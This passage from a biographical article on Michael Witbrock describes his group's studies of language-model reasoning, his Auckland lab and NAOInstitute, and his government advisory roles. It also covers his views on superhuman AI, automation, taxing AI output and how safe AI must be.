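**s**ₜ₊₁ = Σ *αᵢ***h***ᵢ*

where *αᵢ* is the weight of rule *i* and **h***ᵢ* is the result of reading that rule in light of the current state. The rounds give the network a chance to apply one rule after another. The researchers also added a gate that controls how much of the old information each update replaces.

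On questions of depth up to five, the gate raised accuracy from 79% to 88%. RoBERTa-Large, a much larger language model already trained on a great deal of text, reached 97%. On a test that included sentences people had reworded to sound natural, RoBERTa-Large scored 95% and the smaller network 74%.

RoBERTa's high scores did not always reflect general reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers trained both networks on problems whose rules came in a fixed order, then tested them on problems with shuffled rules. RoBERTa's score dropped from 99.7% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing, and the smaller network's dropped to 74.7%. Bao and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa had relied on the order of the rules. This is plausible, but the shuffled problems also involved ten times as many people and things and more than three times as many relations, which could account for part of the drop. When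 the researchers trained the networks on the shuffled problems and tested them on the ordered ones, RoBERTa scored 93% and the smaller network 85%.

RoBERTa was also less accurate on longer chains. After training on depths up to two, it got 93% of depth-two questions right, but only 56% at depth three and 45% at depth five. Bao and colleagues therefore created PARARULE-Plus, a collection of nearly 400,000 problems of depths two to five. Adding it to the training data raised accuracy to 77% at depth three and 66% at depth five. The new data included long chains, so this gain does not show that RoBERTa learned to extend short ones by itself. When the original training data already covered every depth, adding PARARULE-Plus made almost no difference at depth five and reduced accuracy at depth three from 91% to 83%.

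### Puzzles with unstated rules

Abstract reasoning requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, whereas deduction problems supply the rules. Gendron, Bao, Witbrock and the Auckland computer scientist Gillian Dobbie tested language models on abstract reasoning puzzles in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023). They added the word "strong" to the title before the study appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2024.

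In one puzzle, some objects switch on a light, and the model sees six observations:

| Objects present | Light |
|---|---|
| Cyan cylinder | On |
| Gray rubber cube | Off |
| Cyan cylinder, gray rubber cube | On |
| Blue cube | Off |
| Gray cylinder, gray metal cube | Off |
| Red sphere, yellow cube | On |

The model then has to predict whether the light will be on when only the red sphere is present. The correct answer is "undetermined", because either the sphere or the yellow cube might have turned on the light, and no observation shows which one did.

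The researchers converted several of the puzzles from pictures into descriptions or numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4 and Text-Davinci-3, both from OpenAI, and for Zephyr-7B, generally the best of the small open models on questions without answer choices.

| Task | GPT-4 | Text-Davinci-3 | Zephyr-7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transform a grid of numbers | 11.9 | 10.5 | 1.5 | – |
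| Transform a list | 51.4 | 40.4 | 29.2 | – |
| Put color words in an order set by numbers | 30.4 | 31.4 | 4.3 | – |
| Use one number to find others in a list | 17.7 | 22.8 | 20.9 | – |
| Continue a series of shapes | 41.0 | 34.3 | 0.9 | – |
| The same, with eight possible answers | 69.7 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Discover that the answer depends on whether a letter is in a list | 62.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
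| Light puzzle, in words | 27.2 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.3 |
| Light puzzle, in numbers | 51.2 | 42.7 | 51.6 | 33.3 |

Some scores are lower than random guessing would produce because a model could give an answer that was not among the choices. For the small models in particular, the test therefore measured the ability to follow the format as well as to find the rule.

The usual ways of improving answers did not help much. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning first slightly lowered its score on the list task, to 47.6%. When models were asked to write a program for the hidden rule, the programs almost always ran but often computed the wrong thing. Giving 16 examples instead of four helped the two strongest models with lists, raising their scores to up to about 60%.

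Training on the puzzles themselves raised the score of LLaMA2, a small open model, from 13.5% to 97.7% on the series of shapes. On new arrangements, its score rose from 7% to 56% with four shapes and from 0% to 54% with one shape inside another. Gendron and colleagues took the lower scores on the new arrangements as evidence that the model had not learned to combine abstract rules, but the gains show that something it learned did carry over.

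The researchers suspected that language models of this type lack basic properties needed for strong abstract reasoning. Their experiments could not establish this, since the models of 2023 might have failed because of their size or training. Language models have since become far better at reasoning, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The study's concern about memory still applies. GPT-4 had already learned about shape series of this kind, a standard intelligence test, and about common operations on lists. A good score on such a task may partly reflect familiarity, so testing whether a model can find a new rule requires puzzles it has not seen.

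### Cause and effect

Gendron and colleagues suggested that models would generalize better if they reasoned about causes. A model that has learned only that umbrellas and wet streets occur together might predict that banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry, while a model that represents rain as the cause of both would not make that mistake.

Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie had surveyed research on causality earlier in 2023. Gendron also led a study, with Witbrock and others, that modeled the behavior of social animals by looking for causal structure in it. In 2024 he, Witbrock, Dobbie and two colleagues asked whether a language model can learn separate causal mechanisms and reuse each one when the others change.

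The group then turned to counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a shop might lose customers in a month when it raises its prices and the road outside is closed. Would it have lost them without the price rise? Records of prices and sales are not enough to answer this. The answer also depends on how each cause affects sales, and on keeping the road closed in the imagined case.

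*Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) addressed counterfactual questions in text, and *Causal Cartographer* (2025) extended this work with a two-part system. One part extracts causal relationships from text and joins them into a network, and the other uses the network to work through a counterfactual question step by step. The system outperformed methods in which a language model simply writes out its reasoning, and it needed much less computation because it could leave out information with no causal bearing on the question.

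The system resembles Cyc in that its network of causes is a kind of knowledge base. Software builds this network from text, whereas at Cycorp people had to enter or check most of the facts. Accuracy remains a problem, because the text may be wrong about a cause, and even careful reasoning from a false causal link leads to a wrong answer.

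## The Auckland professorship, public roles and stated aims

Witbrock returned to New Zealand in 2019. That June, the University of Auckland announced that he had joined under the Entrepreneurial Universities programme. The Tertiary Education Commission, which funds New Zealand's universities, ran this government scheme to bring leading researchers into the country. Chris Hipkins, then education minister, said the government was investing about NZ$4 million in AI research. Computerworld noted that he gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much went to Witbrock's new laboratory.

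### From Broad AI Lab to Strong AI Lab

The laboratory started as the Broad AI Lab. Witbrock's former IBM colleague Bowen Zhou coined the term "broad AI", according to the University of Auckland's 2020 interview *AI for everyone and the end of work as we know it*. A broad AI would reuse its knowledge across subjects, work through complex questions and explain its answers in ordinary language, whereas a chess program does one thing extremely well.

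The lab's name changed to Strong AI Lab sometime between 2020 and 2024. His University of Auckland staff profile, *Professor Michael Witbrock*, used the new name in August 2026, though an undated notice for doctoral applicants on the same site still had the old one. The lab uses "strong AI" to mean broad abilities to understand and reason, whereas philosophers often use it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

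The lab's stated purpose has also shifted slightly. Witbrock's biography for a November 2019 talk at Otago said that the lab wanted to maximize the near-term benefit of AI to New Zealand's entrepreneurs and businesses, and more generally to achieve "the best social and civilizational impacts of increasingly powerful AI". The summary on his current profile includes the second aim but not the first.

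### The NAOInstitute

Witbrock also founded the university's institute for Natural, Artificial and Organisational Intelligence, the NAOInstitute, according to the University of Auckland's 2024 profile of him, *The architects of AI*. The Strong AI Lab is part of the institute. The institute's founding date is uncertain, but it held its first seminar on May 2, 2023, at the Auckland Art Gallery, according to the AI Forum's *Inaugural NAOI Seminar on Artificial Intelligence*. Witbrock directs the institute with Gill Dobbie, who co-wrote the lab's studies of abstract reasoning and causality. She has worked at the university since 2001, according to its staff listing.

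The institute studies how people, organizations and machines think, and how this knowledge could improve the world's wellbeing. It includes organizations because they too take in information and make decisions. No single employee of a hospital, for example, has read all its records or controls all its decisions. The University of Auckland's *NAOInstitute* adds that the research incorporates tikanga Māori (Māori customs and values) and that the institute wants strong relationships with hapū (Māori kinship groups).

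The NAOInstitute calls itself transdisciplinary, but 16 of the 18 researchers and industry experts on its *Our Team* page in September 2025 belonged to the School of Computer Science. The others were Jason Brown, a linguist, and Madeline Newman, the executive director of the AI Forum, an association of New Zealand's AI community. Affiliated groups elsewhere in the country apply AI to farming and evolutionary biology, according to the institute's *Affiliated Research Groups*.

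One of the two studies described in the NAOInstitute's *Our Research* involves Brown's field. Brown, Witbrock, Joshua Bensemann and Vithya Yogarajan asked whether data alone can preserve an endangered language. Collecting data is only part of preserving a language, because recordings and texts capture it at one moment. A language model trained on them may imitate the sentences without learning all the rules and meanings that speakers know, particularly if no speaker is left to correct it.

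In the other study, Michael Merry, Pat Riddle and Jim Warren propose a definition of explainable AI. Under their definition, whether a model is explainable depends on its purpose, its audience and the language of the explanation. For example, an explanation of a diagnosis may satisfy an engineer but be useless to a patient.

The institute also holds public events. Its first symposium, in 2023, was about fears of automation at work, and another in August 2024 was about creativity, according to the NAOInstitute's *Our Events*.

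### Advising the government

Witbrock has served on at least two official advisory panels. Minutes in *AI* (2023), from the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, list him among the outside members of a panel that met on July 26, 2023. Juliet Gerrard, the chief science advisor, and Ian Town of the Ministry of Health co-chaired it.

He became chair of a second body, the AI Expert Advisory Panel, in 2025. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Government Chief Digital Officer appoints AI Expert Advisory Panel* (2025) announced the appointment on June 30. The panel advises on how government agencies can use AI responsibly to deliver and modernize public services. Its other members are:

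- Frith Tweedie of Simply Privacy, a consultancy
- Paul Littlefair of Kiwibank
- Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato, who is Co-Director Māori of its AI institute
- David Shanks of Inland Revenue, the tax department
- David Downs of New Zealand Story, which promotes the country abroad

The Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads digital policy across the public service, appointed the panel's members for up to two years and sets its direction. The officer can commission technical analyses or reviews of an agency's work from them. The members only advise, and the officer's *GCDO appoints AI panel to guide responsible AI use in public service* says that policy will reflect the government's views rather than those of individual members.

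The panel has no oversight powers, as *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* points out. The charter is a set of commitments by New Zealand agencies about their use of algorithms. A 2021 review suggested that the government consider creating a body to oversee it, and the Government Chief Digital Officer has since promised a central register of AI by 2027. It is unclear whether Witbrock's panel had any part in that promise, or what advice it has given since 2025.

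Other academics want a stronger institution. In September 2026 several called for a national AI office or institute (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*). One was Alistair Knott, who had served with Witbrock on the 2023 panel. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington proposed an institute with a mandate to oversee and govern the use of AI (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*).

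### Other posts, patents and honors

Witbrock helped start the AI for Good Foundation before he moved to Auckland, and later became its chair. The foundation is separate from AI for Good, a program and annual summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. He has also advised the European Commission on reasoning and on collaboration between people and computers.

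The table shows the latest dated evidence for each post.

| Post | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Professor of computer science and head of the Strong AI Lab | August 2026 (University of Auckland) |
| Co-director of the NAOInstitute | September 2025 (NAOInstitute) |
| Chair of the AI Expert Advisory Panel | June 2025, for up to two years (Department of Internal Affairs) |
| Chair of the AI for Good Foundation | 2025 (Government Chief Digital Officer) |
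| Member of the AI Forum's executive council | 2025 (Government Chief Digital Officer) |
| Scientific director of Precision Driven Health, a health-data research partnership | 2024 (HRNZ) |
| Member of the university's Centre for Brain Research | 2024 (HRNZ) |

As of December 2026, he is therefore still a professor and head of the lab, and he probably still chairs the panel, since a full term would run to mid-2027. The government's 2025 biography mentions his Precision Driven Health role alongside his IBM job as one his career "has included", so he may no longer hold it.

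The same biography gives the subject of his Otago degree as physiological psychology, the study of how the brain and body produce behavior.

None of his biographies from the university, HRNZ or the government mentions an award or fellowship. The university's staff listing shows fellowships for several of his colleagues, but only degrees for him. His IBM title, "Distinguished research staff member", was a job grade. In 2019 the university credited him with seven United States patents, while the HRNZ biography says six, perhaps because it reuses an older text.

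### Machines smarter than people

Witbrock traces his interest in AI to seeing *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a boy in Dunedin. HAL, the film's intelligent computer, made him want to build something as intelligent as a person. When he took up the Auckland post in 2019, he said that if machines ever became at least as smart as people, "they must be for the good of humankind".

That August, Witbrock (2019) argued in *Why it's ideal to delegate complex tasks to AI* that such machines would be useful in fields too complex for people to handle well, such as biology and economics. People can consider only a few concepts at once and are slow to communicate them, he wrote, which is adequate for everyday life but forces them to oversimplify these fields and leads to mistakes. In medicine, he imagined an AI system that would take in the whole research literature, comparable patients' records and the genomes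 of the patient and the infection. A team of human experts would contribute local knowledge and care, and would work with the system to design a treatment for that patient.

He also thought AI could make up for a small country's shortage of experts. New Zealand may have one or none on a subject where a large country has a hundred. Lensen was more cautious in 2026. Because New Zealand is too small to compete to build the largest models, he wanted it to adopt AI critically and responsibly, and he considered public distrust of AI a good thing.

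In the 2020 interview, Witbrock argued that AI would become smarter than people. He reasoned that humans are only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, dolphins or the kea, a New Zealand parrot, and pulled ahead recently, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped at the highest level possible. Computers also avoid some human limits, such as a single thread of attention and an unreliable memory. The comparison with animals is a good reason to think greater intelligence is possible, but it isn't evidence of when it might be reached.

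Witbrock's forecasts about AI have become more specific. In 2019 he was almost certain that general AI would arrive within 156 years, the time since the writer Samuel Butler had described the evolution of machines in a Christchurch newspaper, and thought it would probably come much sooner. In 2020 he expected a real version of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, well before the end of the century, though not one that murdered people. By 2024 he was telling New Zealanders to prepare for major social change within five to ten years. In his latest known public remarks on the subject, in 2025, he told a staff forum that superhuman minds and effects on civilization seemed to be on the way, according to the University of Auckland's *University AI expert Witbrock tapped by government for advice*. He added that people would benefit most in countries that worked out how to integrate AI into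 society.

### Work and taxes

Witbrock rejects the common view that new jobs will replace those lost to AI, as they did after earlier inventions. Looms took over weaving, but weavers could learn other work. He said in 2020 that the goal of AI is to automate every mental task, including those of professors and reporters. If that goal is met, computers will be able to do the new jobs too.

Witbrock concluded that societies must value people for being human, whether or not they are useful. He thinks judging people by their usefulness is a fairly recent habit. His 2019 essay lists other things to reward, including people's contributions to social and cultural life and their care for nature. He thinks New Zealand could lead this change because it is small, has a welfare system and has often tried social reforms, such as votes for women, early.

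People would still need an income, and in 2024 Witbrock suggested gradually increasing income support or taxing what AI systems produce. New Zealand taxes personal income at rates of up to 39%, and he saw no reason not to tax the value an AI system adds at a similar rate when it does work that a person would otherwise be paid for. In his view, AI should be much cheaper than human labor but does not have to be free.

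Suppose a company pays a worker $100 for a task that an AI system can do for $10. A 40% tax on the $90 saving would raise $36, and the company would still pay only $46. If the worker was taxed at the top rate, the $36 would cover most of the $39 the government lost in income tax, but none would be left to replace the worker's $61 in lost take-home pay. For workers on lower tax rates, some revenue would be left over, but much less than the lost wage. Any real replacement for wages would have to come from a higher tax or from economic growth. Witbrock expects that embracing AI could make New Zealand richer faster than other countries, though he added that he is not an economist.

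### How safe AI has to be

In the 2024 profile, Witbrock also objected to the demand that all uses of AI be 100% safe before they begin. His argument runs as follows:

1. People largely run today's systems, and these are not completely safe either. They often do harm that nobody intended.
2. Minorities suffer more of this harm, because the designers of many systems did not have them in mind.
3. Almost every concern about AI applies to people too. Language models state invented things as fact, which is usually called hallucination. Witbrock prefers "confabulation" and says that humans do it all the time.
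4. AI has enormous potential benefits, and it would be wrong to list its risks without weighing them against these.
5. Demanding complete safety is therefore unrealistic, and an AI system can be worth using even if it sometimes does harm.

The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that an AI system should be compared with whatever it would replace. Imagine a hospital where doctors miss six tumors in every hundred and an AI system would miss four. If the hospital waits for a system that misses none, it will miss two more tumors in every hundred in the meantime. This is a strong case against requiring perfection, but it does not settle how safe a system should be or who should decide.

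Counting errors also leaves out whether anyone can correct them. Rocky Scopelliti, an Australian futurologist, argues that the immediate danger is organizations handing decisions to AI before they have clear rules. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Professor warns on AI authority, not consciousness* that he is concerned AI systems can shape loans, jobs and medical treatment before people can meaningfully intervene. Scopelliti was not responding to Witbrock, but his concern weakens the third premise, because human and AI systems with equal error rates can do different amounts of harm. Someone wrongly turned down by a loan officer can try another bank, but may meet the same mistake everywhere if every bank uses the same model.

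The second premise supports AI only if AI treats minorities better than existing systems do, and a model trained on records of unfair decisions may learn to repeat them. In his research, Witbrock aims partly to keep AI from copying human flaws. A project on his University of Auckland profile shows the practical difficulty. The project would use neural networks to study the genetics of gout in Māori and Pacific people. Much of the available genetic data comes from people of European ancestry, so the researchers plan to correct for this bias.

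Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, told Mitchell that people are already using AI to make sexualized images of others without their consent, mostly of women and girls. She warned against centering the safety debate on the most advanced models, because these harms do not depend on future abilities. Witbrock's comparison with human-run systems is little help here, because the images do not replace a service that people previously provided less safely.

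Witbrock does not appear to have answered these objections directly. His 2019 essay partly answers Scopelliti, because it describes AI working alongside human experts, who could catch a bad treatment plan before it reached the patient. But experts need experience to spot such mistakes, and Witbrock expects AI to take over the jobs in which people now gain it.
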